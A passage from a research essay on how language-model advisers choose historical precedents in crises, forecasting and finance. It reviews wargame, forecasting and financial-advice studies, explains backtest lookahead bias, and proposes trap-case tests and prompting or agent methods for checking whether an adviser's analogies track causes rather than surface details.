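| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each decision had between three and six options, so random guessing would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students only slightly more often than chance. Low agreement doesn't mean the models chose worse, since the students were not experts and the exercises had no right answers.

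Both studies measure the models' actions rather than their use of analogies. Solopova and colleagues did examine the models' stated reasons, using GPT-4o to sort them into categories such as cooperation, international law and reputation. The models' arguments tended to favour stability and working together. But the categories cover types of argument, not historical cases. If a model had argued that a threat must be credible because appeasement failed in the 1930s, the coding would have recorded the point about credibility but not the precedent.

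In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models played the leaders of opposing states in nuclear crises, with country profiles that recalled the Cold War. The paper argues that the models were not merely matching Cold War patterns, because different models behaved in radically different ways with the same profiles. If the Cold War cues had determined their behavior, all the models should have managed the crises carefully and stopped short of using nuclear weapons.

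This shows that the cues did not determine the outcome, but the models could still have been reasoning from the Cold War, which supports conflicting lessons. One model might have followed the compromise that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis, and another the belief that standing firm over Berlin had worked. A more direct test would change the historical cues but keep the military problem the same, as Gilovich did with his students.

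### The June 2025 template

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They had also attacked it in June 2025, in a 12-day war in which the strikes stayed fairly contained and Iran's retaliation was restrained. That war was a very tempting precedent because it had involved the same countries and air strikes only eight months earlier.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked five models about the new war as it developed. For each of 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, they gave the models only news published before that moment. The models had finished training before the war began, so their training data could not have included how it went.

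When asked whether the first strikes would grow into a broader campaign, several models rejected the comparison with the June 2025 operation. In discussing what it called the "June 2025 Template" problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the operation had been a one-off and that Iran's leaders, having survived it, no longer feared total war. Gemini 3.1 Flash made a similar argument.

This is the best available sign that a model can reject a surface analogy in a real crisis. Both models identified a difference and explained how it would change the outcome. Ball and McGeorge Bundy did not always explain this in their lists for Vietnam. The war did spread, so the models were right to reject the comparison.

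But the evidence is a handful of quotations. Li, Li and Zhou picked examples from the answers, and they don't report how many answers accepted the June precedent and how many rejected it. The models had also just read many news articles, starting with 158 for the first moment. If a commentator had explained why this war would differ from the last one, a model could have repeated the point without making the comparison itself. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because surviving an attack could also make a government more cautious.

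Claude's answers to two questions about the same day are also hard to reconcile. In one, Claude wrote that Iran's leaders had lost their fear of total war. In the other, Claude predicted that Iran would not bomb indiscriminately, partly because it had "consistently sought" to avoid overwhelming American retaliation. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, but Claude treated Iran's past restraint as out of date in the first answer and used it to predict Iran's behavior in the second. Li, Li and Zhou asked each question separately, so Claude could not compare its answers. An official who asked only one of the questions would not have noticed the problem either.

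Li, Li and Zhou also scored the models' forecasts on 42 questions whose outcomes they could check:

Score = 1 − average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not)

A model that gave an 80% chance to something that then happened would score 0.8 on that question. Always answering 50% would score 0.5.

The five models averaged 0.72. Their average was highest on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production, at 0.79. They averaged 0.67 on questions about political signals and whether the war would cross new thresholds. The lowest scores came on March 3, when nine countries were already involved and the question was how much further the war would spread. Claude scored 0.35 and Gemini 0.42, so both would have done better by answering 50% every time.

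This fits the pattern in *The Illusion of What If*, where models handled scientific scenarios better than other kinds. A halt in gas production has fairly predictable effects on prices, while the effect of a leader's death on a war depends on what many people decide to do. However, the scores also depend on how confidently each model expresses itself, and some events that had not happened when Li, Li and Zhou finished their study could still have happened later.

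These scores measure forecasts, and a good forecast can rest on a poor analogy. Li, Li and Zhou saved the models' answers, so someone could count the precedents in them. No published study appears to have done this for any war.

### Advice for ordinary savers

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send a language model for advice on spending and investing. The researchers gave messages like these to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year.

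Most of the advice was sound by the standards of economic theory. GPT-5.2 steered almost everyone into broad share funds and away from individual shares and cryptocurrency, and it reduced the proportion of shares after age 45. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, unlike many of the real respondents. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

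The advice also changed with a label that should have mattered little. Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a sentence such as "I am a man" at random. GPT-5.2 recommended putting more money in share funds when the same message was labeled as coming from a man. The label accounted for about a third of the overall gap between advice to men and women, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. Labels for race had essentially no effect.

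Changing the gender label is a cleaner test of surface changes than swapping countries, because the message already describes the person's finances. Gender still carries some information, since women live longer on average. But a longer retirement is little reason to hold fewer shares, and may be a reason to hold more.

GPT-5.2 also relied on simple rules and round numbers. It recommended sharp spending cuts to simulated people who had lost their jobs, even when they had enough savings to avoid them. This resembles the medical trap cases, where models often kept to the familiar diagnosis. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Choukhmane and colleagues measured the model's advice, not how it arrived at that advice.

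Surface analogy may not be a serious danger when people ask for general investment advice. Advice to spread investments and keep some cash in reserve draws on a reference class of very many households rather than a single precedent. The danger is greater when an investor asks whether the AI boom will end like the dot-com boom.

### Why a remembered crisis is a bad test

Investment firms usually check a new method with a backtest, which applies the method to past data and calculates how much money it would have made. Backtests fail for a language model whose training data describes what happened next.

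Suppose a firm asks a model to imagine that it is September 15, 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers has just filed for bankruptcy, and the firm wants to know whether to sell its American shares. The model could advise holding them because share prices soon recovered in 1998 after other banks rescued the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. It could also cite the early 1930s, when one bank failure led to another and prices kept falling, as a reason to sell.

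The model chooses the 1930s. Its stated reason is that Lehman, like the banks of that period, depended on money that lenders could withdraw at short notice, so fear about one bank would spread to others. It advises the firm to sell. Over the next six months, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost almost half its value, so the advice would have been excellent.

The reasoning is good too, but the model may have started with the memorized fall in prices and picked a precedent that ended the same way. Its training data includes many accounts of the crash, many of which compare it to the 1930s. A model that had worked out the comparison from Lehman's debts would give the same advice and the same reasons, so the backtest can't show which process the model used.

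Testing the model on more crises doesn't solve the problem. By late March 2020, the pandemic had cut the same index by about a third. Anyone who took 2008 as the precedent would have expected prices to keep falling for months, but prices were back at their previous peak by August. A model that has memorized what prices did in both crises can use earlier bank failures as a precedent when asked about 2008 and reject 2008 as a precedent when asked about 2020. It will then seem very good at judging which precedents fit, even if it only recalled the outcomes.

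*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites Benhenda's finding that language models can recall past S&P 500 values exactly if the dates fall within their training data.

This memory affects forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how well Llama 3.3 70B could recall an outcome without seeing any news. The model's forecasts from the news tended to look more accurate where its recall was stronger. That link disappeared in 2024, just after the model's training data ended. In a second test, on companies' investment spending, a typical increase in recall raised the forecasts' apparent predictive power by about 12%. So memory accounted for some of the model's apparent skill, but these results don't suggest it accounted for all of it.

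Some of the profits in trading studies may come from language models already knowing what happened later. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), earlier research found that much of the models' extra return vanished after corrections for this knowledge and for survivorship bias.

*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) tests whether a model's forecasts merely reflect memorized data. One check compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over a period that only GPT-4o's training data covered. Another builds a portfolio using only what the model has memorized about past currency returns. If the model's forecasts did no better than that portfolio, they would add nothing beyond what it had memorized.

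Removing names and dates makes recall harder but not impossible. A description of a large New York investment bank that fails days after the government takes over two mortgage giants still identifies Lehman. Removing enough detail to hide the year may also remove the debts and the mortgages, the causes that a good analogy needs. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome is also unreliable, according to research cited by Li, Li and Zhou.

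A safer method is to test a model on events that happened after its training, as Li, Li and Zhou did with the war in Iran. This is harder for markets, because a model may be replaced after only a year or so and most years do not contain a financial crisis.

### The same precedent for everyone

Most people who consult a language model use one of a few products. If these products tend to suggest the same precedent, many seemingly independent advisers could repeat the same comparison. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens, so the risk is an inference from other evidence.

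Suppose five advisers each have a 60% chance of choosing a sound precedent. If they choose independently, a majority of them will be right about 68% of the time. If all five get their precedent from the same model, and that model is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, but their unanimous advice will look more convincing than a split vote. In financial markets, investors who all conclude that the market is repeating 2000 may also sell at the same time and help cause the crash they fear.

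Some evidence suggests that models lean the same way. All eight models in the CSIS benchmark favoured escalation by the same three countries. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar financial advice from models made by two companies. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement in the crisis exercises on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The six models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 when the students' choices were included.

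Adding the group of students to the six models lowered the agreement score only from 0.41 to 0.39, but just six of the 21 possible pairs include the students. If the overall score is roughly an average over pairs, agreement between a typical model and the students was about 0.34, which is still not much lower. These scores also measure only agreement on actions. Two models can recommend the same sanctions based on different precedents, or give opposite advice based on the same one.

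People also rely on the same precedents without AI. Munich dominated the thinking of a generation of Western leaders, and investors compared new booms to the dot-com bubble for years before they could ask a chatbot. A model that suggested a less familiar case, like the Rolls-Royce engines in the drone maker's problem, would make advice more varied.

The opposite risk is also possible, because a model's choice of precedent can depend on how the user describes the case, as GPT-3.5's did for the Capitol riot. In a debate like the one over Vietnam, the model would give Rusk the Korean War as a precedent and Ball the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, and each could cite its answer to the president as support for his own view.

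## How to test an adviser's use of analogies

Testers need to change both the surface and the causal structure of the same cases to detect both an adviser that applies its precedent to everything and one that rejects every precedent. Letter-string puzzles can't detect the first kind of adviser, and trap cases can't detect the second.

### A bank run told four ways

Suppose testers want to know whether an adviser can properly use an episode from 2008 as an analogy. The banks and figures in this example are invented. In the 2008 episode, a New York mortgage lender had sound loans but ran out of cash when frightened depositors withdrew their money. The central bank lent it enough to pay them, and the lender later repaid the loan in full.

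In the new case, a bank has $5 billion in cash and loans worth $105 billion. It owes depositors $100 billion, and they want $30 billion of that this week. The bank is $25 billion short of cash, but it owns more than it owes. The precedent fits because, if the central bank lends it the $25 billion, the bank can meet this week's withdrawals and will then have $105 billion in loans against $95 billion in debts, so it can eventually pay everyone.

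If we change one figure, so that the loans are worth only $85 billion, the bank still needs $25 billion this week. But once it has borrowed the money, it will owe $95 billion and own $85 billion, so it is insolvent. An emergency loan would pay the depositors who left first and leave a $10 billion loss for everyone else. The central bank should refuse, and the government should close the bank or find someone to cover the loss.

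Testers can write each version with details from 2008 (New York, mortgage bonds, officials worrying about Lehman Brothers) or with neutral ones (Bank K, in an unnamed country).

| | Lack of cash (structure kept) | Insolvency (structure changed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 names (surface kept) | Lend | Don't lend (the trap case) |
| Neutral names (surface changed) | Lend | Don't lend |

The test needs the neutral insolvency case, which shares neither names nor causes with the source. Without it, nobody could tell whether an adviser that fails the trap case was misled by the names or can't recognise an insolvent bank.

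Both versions need the full balance sheet, because names carry information, as country names did in the CSIS benchmark. The bank in trouble should also be fictional, because economists still disagree about whether Lehman was insolvent or only short of cash, and a model may remember what happened to Lehman.

As a precaution when writing trap cases, Chen and colleagues took each new finding from a database of what the rival disease looks like, instead of letting a language model make one up. Their physicians then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether the edit was minimal and whether the wording gave it away. Bank supervisors could check trap cases in the same way.

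### Two advisers with the same score

Suppose the testers write 100 bank runs and tell each one in all four ways, which makes 400 cases. The adviser has to choose between lending and not lending. Two invented models get these results:

| Right answers out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 names, lack of cash | 95 | 70 |
| Neutral names, lack of cash | 50 | 70 |
| 2008 names, insolvency | 40 | 70 |
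| Neutral names, insolvency | 95 | 70 |
| All 400 cases | 280 (70%) | 280 (70%) |

The rate of correct transfer, or recall, is the share of lack-of-cash cases in which the model recommends lending. Precision is the share of its recommendations to lend that are right. Model A recommends lending in 145 of the 200 cases where it should and in 65 where it shouldn't.

Correct transfer = 145 ÷ 200 = 72.5%

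Precision = 145 ÷ (145 + 65) = 69%

Model B gets 70% on both, so these measures hardly separate the models either, but the trap rate does. Suppose that after the bank becomes insolvent, Model A still recommends lending in 57 of the 95 cases it gets right with 2008 names. Its trap rate is then 57 ÷ 95, or 60%. If Model B does so in 21 of its 70 cases, its trap rate is 30%.

| | Model A | Model B |
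|---|---|---|
| Correct transfer, all cases | 72.5% | 70% |
| Correct transfer, neutral names only | 50% | 70% |
| Precision, all cases | 69% | 70% |
| Precision, 2008 names only | 61% | 70% |
| Trap rate | 60% | 30% |

Model A recommends lending in 155 of the 200 cases with 2008 names and in 55 of the 200 with neutral names, although the right number is 100 in each set. Model B makes just as many mistakes, but they don't depend on the names.

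With 100 cases in a cell, chance can easily move a score of 50% by ten points in either direction. The difference between the trap rates is too large to be explained by chance, but the one-point difference in precision could easily be chance.

Real advice has more than two options, so testers should also measure the share of pairs in which the model gets both the original and the trap case right, which Chen and colleagues call robust accuracy. It would be 38% for Model A and 49% for Model B. For GPT-5 on the medical pairs, it was about 16%.

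### Asking more than once

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one changed answer proves little. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging a model's explanations from a single run for this reason. Testers should first run the unaltered case several times to learn how often the advice changes anyway.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, set a demanding standard for deciding whether editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour. They collected 30 answers to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the shift was at most 15. They excluded edits with shifts in between.

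*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, also measures consistency. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%.

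Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries.

The result provides little evidence about analogies in particular, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and most requests for advice contain no pictures. The benchmark lists structural analogy as a skill but has no questions in that category. It is more useful as an example of how to score a test. If the bank test gave credit only when a model answered all four versions of a bank run correctly, Model A would score about 18% and Model B about 24%, assuming independent errors.

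The benchmark's makers also keep 432 of its 544 questions private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Testers of analogies should do the same, because models soon become familiar with a misleading analogy once it is published.

### Cues, framings and missing names

Variable names alone can mislead a model. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B on a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The code's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Given 10 and 2, the code returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the inputs were called "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

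A historical version of this check would add cues like Gilovich's to the bank run, such as giving the bank's lawyers offices on Lehman Street. Some copies should instead get an equally irrelevant detail with no historical association, such as an office on Elm Street, because any added sentence might change the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had one model write such edits and different models judge the results, since a model may favour its own text. Two people then checked 100 of the edited stories. All preserved the original conflict, and 94 passed every check.

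Testers can describe a dispute twice, once in each side's vocabulary, to see whether the model gives each side the precedent that side would like. Both descriptions should contain the same checkable facts, unlike the two accounts of the Capitol riot. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which models endorsed conflicting views of a dispute in nearly half of cases, depending on how the story was framed. Testers should record the model's recommendation as well as the precedent, since the same precedent can support opposite advice.

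After removing names and dates from a case, testers can check whether it is anonymous by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which event the case describes. If the model names the event, for example by answering "Lehman Brothers", the case is still identifiable.

When testers use events that happened after a model was trained, the model should name its precedent before it gives a probability, so that testers can later compare forecasts based on different precedents. Testers also need a score that doesn't reward exaggeration. The score used for the Iran war forecasts is 1 minus the average gap between forecast and outcome, so a model can improve its expected score by exaggerating. If a model estimates that an event is 70% likely, its expected score is 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. Squaring each gap before averaging removes this incentive, because the expected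 penalty is then 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

### Does the advice depend on the precedent?

A model that cites the 2008 lender may have recommended the loan for some other reason and added the precedent afterwards. The obvious test is to remove or replace the precedent and see whether the recommendation changes.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran a similar test on legal decisions in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They told seven open models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, to name the legal authority behind each verdict. The models named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the task. The researchers then changed the authority and kept the facts the same.

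In one task, the models had to pick the legal rule stated in a passage from an American court decision. Replacing the name of the precedent in the passage with "Doe v. Roe" changed their choice in at most 22% of cases. The models may still have relied on the precedent, because the rest of the passage could have contained everything they needed from it, so testers should replace what happened in a precedent as well as its name.

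A second task used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Suppose prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters. This may violate the right to private life, but it is not obviously torture, so a model should often change its verdict when the question changes from privacy to torture. Six models did so in 31% to 59% of cases. Merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested this way, so part of the effect was noise.

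Two articles can also correctly lead to the same verdict, so the clearest evidence comes from cases where the right answer had to change. A task on confidentiality agreements had 12 such cases, and the models kept their old verdict in a third to a half of them. Sadhu and colleagues used small samples and no frontier models, and asking about another article or clause changes the question as well as the authority. Nobody appears to have run the same test on historical precedents in policy or investment advice.

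For the bank run, testers could put the precedent in the briefing and ask the adviser for the probability that the bank will repay an emergency loan. They could then detect an effect too small to change a recommendation to lend.

| Change to the briefing | Expected effect if the precedent matters |
|---|---|
| Reword the precedent | None |
| Replace it with another bank that borrowed and recovered | Little or none |
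| Delete it | Probability falls |
| Replace it with an unrelated story | Same as deleting it |
| Replace it with a similar bank that borrowed and collapsed | Probability falls further |

The test needs a case where the precedent should affect the advice. With a full and reliable balance sheet, a good adviser would recommend the loan without any history, so deleting the precedent should change very little. But if the adviser can't tell from the briefing whether depositors will keep withdrawing after the loan, past runs are useful evidence, and deleting the precedent should change the probability.

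Advice can also have more than one sufficient reason. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family whose application for public housing fails because they have too much money. They also own a suitable home, which rules them out by itself. A model told them, truthfully, that their assets were too high. If they spent the money and applied again, they would be refused because of the home. A model may also have three precedents for lending, any one of which would be enough for it to recommend the loan. Removing only one would leave the advice unchanged, and that precedent would seem to have had no effect, so testers should remove them one at a time and then all together.

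Precedents that the model comes up with itself are harder to test. Testers can rewrite the precedent in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there, but the model may just go along with the new text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured how misleading this can be in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had to follow chains of invented facts. Editing a written step changed the final answer as predicted 88% of the time, compared with 77% when only the model's internal representation of that step was changed. The gap was largest on the easiest problems. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest treating the effect of editing a precedent as an upper limit on how much the model relies on it.

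### How far to trust a stated reason

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be persuasive, and it may make people trust the advice more.

When reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time, according to earlier research cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), models decided whether patients could join a clinical trial and gave reasons for rejecting them. The researchers then altered the rejected patients' records so that those reasons no longer applied. GPT-5 reversed its decision only 59.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 65%. Some unchanged decisions may have had another reason that the model hadn't listed, and the model that checked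 the altered records could make mistakes.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other language models acted as observers, predicting the behavior of 18 models with and without their explanations, using 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics.

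Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides, but they leave most of the observer's errors uncorrected.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it steered into the men. An official who had read only the first answer would have learned a principle that the model didn't follow. A stated precedent could mislead in the same way, so Mayne and colleagues' method suits analogies.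 If a model's stated reason for recommending a loan is that the 2008 lender's assets exceeded its debts, an observer should be able to predict its advice when the lender's assets don't exceed its debts.

Looking inside the model is not yet a good substitute for such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that translate or sort a model's internal activity. None of them helped the observer predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tools often picked up both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever revealed that one caused the other.

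### Who decides which parallel is sound?

The bank run has a right answer because its writers decided what caused it. Right answers are harder to establish for real events. Ball and Rusk, for example, had much the same facts about Vietnam but disagreed about whether it was like Korea.

One possible standard is a panel of experts. The three history students who ranked parallels for Li and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. But Li and colleagues had left out controversial or often misused parallels, which is partly why they had only 20 events. Their result shows that historians in training can agree on uncontroversial cases, whereas officials mostly argue about the kinds of parallels that were left out.

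Experts get answers wrong even in more exact subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

An agreed causal model gives a firmer standard. Arunkumar V could calculate exactly which changes would reverse a refusal because the housing rules were written down. Historians have no such rules, but testers can state the disputed cause in the question. One version could tell the adviser to assume that North Vietnam directs and supplies the war, and another that most of the fighters are local people with local grievances. Korea is a better guide under the first assumption and Dien Bien Phu under the second. A model that chooses Korea as the guide both times is not using the causes it was given. This tests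 the model's reasoning without requiring testers to settle the history, but it can't show whether the model would pick the right assumption by itself.

Nobody can dispute later outcomes, but they are a poor way to judge a single analogy. Advice based on a sound comparison can still turn out badly through bad luck. The advice may also change the outcome: if a government stands firm because of a comparison with Munich and no war follows, it still won't know whether the other side meant to attack. Luck averages out only over many forecasts. To have an 80% chance of telling an adviser that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, testers would need about 350 separate questions for each adviser. They could find that many questions about economic indicators, but not about wars.

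The agreed causal model seems the best of these standards for trap cases, because only it specifies which difference matters before anyone sees the advice. Expert rankings are more useful for judging which precedents an adviser proposes, as long as testers report disagreements among the experts instead of discarding them. An adviser that presents a disputed parallel as settled should lose marks, whichever side the experts favour.

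Most testers can't afford to have experts grade thousands of answers, so they often use another language model as the judge. The judge may have learned the same famous comparisons as the adviser, from the same books, and may therefore approve a surface analogy for the same reason the adviser proposed it. Li and colleagues' check of their automatic score had a related weakness, because GPT-4 both wrote the suggested parallels and rated how similar the events were.

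The wording of the judge's question matters a lot. When Arunkumar V asked language models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, the models approved nearly all of them, including reasons that would have led to another refusal. A strong judge noticed the problem when he asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking "Is this a good comparison?" about an analogy invites the same easy approval. It would be better to ask whether the cause of the precedent's outcome is present in the new case, and which sentence of the briefing shows it.

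Narrower questions also make it easier to check a judge against people. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort a model's free-form answers into five kinds of verdict, the two agreed 66% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time on whether the answer blamed the narrator at all. If human readers can't agree on what a piece of advice recommends, there is little basis for calling a model's score for it right or wrong.

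## Prompting, training and human review

An adviser that fails the bank-run test might do better with different instructions, further training or a person checking its comparisons. Most of the measured gains come from tests in medicine and tests with short stories, so applying them to wars and markets involves some guesswork.

### Asking a model to criticise its own precedents

Analogical prompting, a technique from 2023, tells a model to recall and solve a few related problems before solving the new one. The model may recall a useful precedent this way, but the technique includes no check that the recalled problems resemble the new one in ways that matter for solving it.

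Li and colleagues added a check in their self-reflection method for finding historical parallels:

1. The model summarises the current event's topic, background, process and result.
2. It proposes five past events, and a program looks them up in Wikipedia to confirm that they happened.
3. The model compares the five with the current event. If one is suitable, the model chooses it and stops.
4. If none is suitable, the model writes a sentence on how to improve the list and goes back to step 2.

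The table gives average scores on Li and colleagues' similarity measure, which has a maximum of 7.7, for the 160 events with no standard parallel.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Name a parallel immediately | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Propose ten, then choose | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Propose ten, then choose using four-part summaries | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Self-reflection | 3.93 | 3.91 |

Self-reflection scored highest, and the history students also ranked its parallels best. But it beat the simpler method with summaries by only 0.10 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 for Llama, and the margins of error overlap.

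The models accepted their first list of events without criticism in about 90% of cases, and did so just as often when it contained only one event. GPT-3.5 scored 3.86 with a single event, so most of its improvement over answering immediately did not come from revising the list or choosing among several events. Allowing 15 candidate events raised the score only to 3.95. Forcing two rounds of criticism raised it to 4.03, but five rounds lowered it to 3.85.

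The criticism also focused on topic and scale rather than causes. In the prompt's worked example, the model looks for a precedent for the COVID-19 pandemic. It sensibly rejects a flood because it has a different theme and a local typhoid outbreak because it was too small, then accepts the 1918 influenza pandemic. GPT-3.5 used the same method when it found a different precedent for each account of the Capitol riot, and self-criticism did not lead it to question either account.

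### Extracting abstractions before comparing stories

Another approach removes surface details before comparing stories. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, had a language model split each story into events and describe them in more general terms. In a story where Johnny keeps working hard and is offered a raise, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "workload", labelled as a struggle and as the story's main event.

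A separate program then does the mapping. It scores how similar the descriptions in the two stories are in meaning, pairs each event with at most one event in the other story, and adds up the scores. It then chooses the candidate story with the highest total.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell below gives Qwen's score first and Llama's second. The columns for the model alone and for abstractions show the best of several versions.

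| Type of problem | Guessing | Model alone matches events | Program compares original events | Program compares abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, four choices | 25% | 41%, 28% | 17%, 16% | 46%, 45% |
| Longer stories, right answer looks similar | 50% | 79%, 76% | 67%, 66% | 69%, 73% |
| Longer stories, right answer looks different | 50% | 52%, 42% | 24%, 20% | 47%, 46% |

When the program compared the original events, it often scored below chance because it chose the wrong story based on surface similarity. Abstracting the events fixed much of this problem. But scores were still slightly below chance when the right answer looked different from the source, which is when an adviser most needs help.

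Summing up each whole story in a single phrase worked better in the hardest cases, but a phrase like "effort brings reward" leaves almost no causal structure to compare.

The abstractions can also mislead the program. It may score "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as similar because both contain "hard work". For the drone maker, a model might describe both razor blades and flight hours as "repeat revenue", which would make razors look like an even better precedent. A useful abstraction would have to show that wear earns the razor maker money but costs the drone maker money.

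Asking for a more rigorous comparison can lower accuracy. When the right answer looked similar, Qwen chose it 88% of the time if asked for each story's overall message, but 52% of the time if asked to match the events one by one.

### Asking what a detail changes

Many advice systems search a library of documents before they answer. This doesn't help much with trap cases, because a search for the altered case returns nearly the same passages as a search for the original. Adewuyi and colleagues tried to fix this in their tests on pregnancy and child health. Their system lists the details of a case, checks which ones the retrieved passages cover, and searches again for the rest with questions of the form "How does this detail change the management of this condition?" It also prompts the model to reach its own diagnosis before reading the passages and to check that the diagnosis explains all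 the key findings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's trap rate fell from 25.8% to 20.3%, or about ten fewer failures in 217 pairs, while its accuracy on the original cases barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from the medical texts, since Claude had no library in the comparison run.

GPT-4o's results allow a fairer comparison, because it had the library both times. Its trap rate fell from 39.4% to 35.9%, but the number of failures only went from 61 to 60. The rate is failures divided by original cases answered correctly, and it fell mainly because GPT-4o got 12 more of those cases right. GPT-4o also got both cases right in 107 pairs, up from 94, so the system improved its diagnoses but barely reduced the number of traps it fell into. Checking for uncovered details without searching for them made no difference.

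For the bank run, the equivalent question would be "How does a fall in the loans' value to $85 billion change the case for lending?" This kind of question is easy to add to any prompt, though Adewuyi and colleagues tested it only in medicine.

### An agent that looks for missing evidence

Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate system for the medical trap cases in MedEinst. It is an agent, meaning that the model works through a series of steps and uses outside tools:

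1. The model lists five likely diagnoses. Separately, it records each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It searches medical databases for evidence that would separate the rival diagnoses.
3. For each diagnosis, it asks what else the patient should have. If an expected finding is missing, it rereads the case, and if the finding still isn't there, the diagnosis loses points.
4. It weighs the resulting scores against its first impression and similar past cases, then decides.

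The score for each diagnosis is a weighted count:

Score = *a* × matching findings − *b* × conflicting findings − *c* × expected findings that are missing

For the young smoker with chest pain, the agent changed its diagnosis from a collapsed lung to a pulmonary embolism. It cited his earlier blood clot as evidence for an embolism, and the lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung as evidence against its first diagnosis. The new answer was the intended one, but the second reason is doubtful because the case description didn't mention a scan.

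The table shows how Qwen3-32B did with and without the agent. The last three columns cover only the trap cases whose originals the model answered correctly.

| Version | Originals right | Old diagnosis repeated (trap rate) | Right new diagnosis | Another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| With the evidence steps | 55% | 38% | 36% | 26% |
| With evidence steps and learned cases | 69% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

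The full agent got both cases right in 24% of pairs, twice as many as the model alone. The trap rate fell from 43.46% to 33.75%, but nearly half of that drop was a shift to other wrong diagnoses. Learning from past cases lowered the trap rate further but did not increase the share of correct new diagnoses.

Preparing those past cases was also a large part of the work. The agent practised on 853 cases with known answers, covering the same diseases as the test, and GPT-5 corrected its mistakes for up to three rounds per case. It also needs several model calls and live database searches for every new patient.

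Having several copies of a model debate was not an effective substitute. Two debating systems built on the same Qwen model got only 30% and 32% of the original cases right, with trap rates of 40% and 42%. Chen and colleagues argue that debate helps when the participants make different mistakes, but copies of a model tend to make the same initial mistake.

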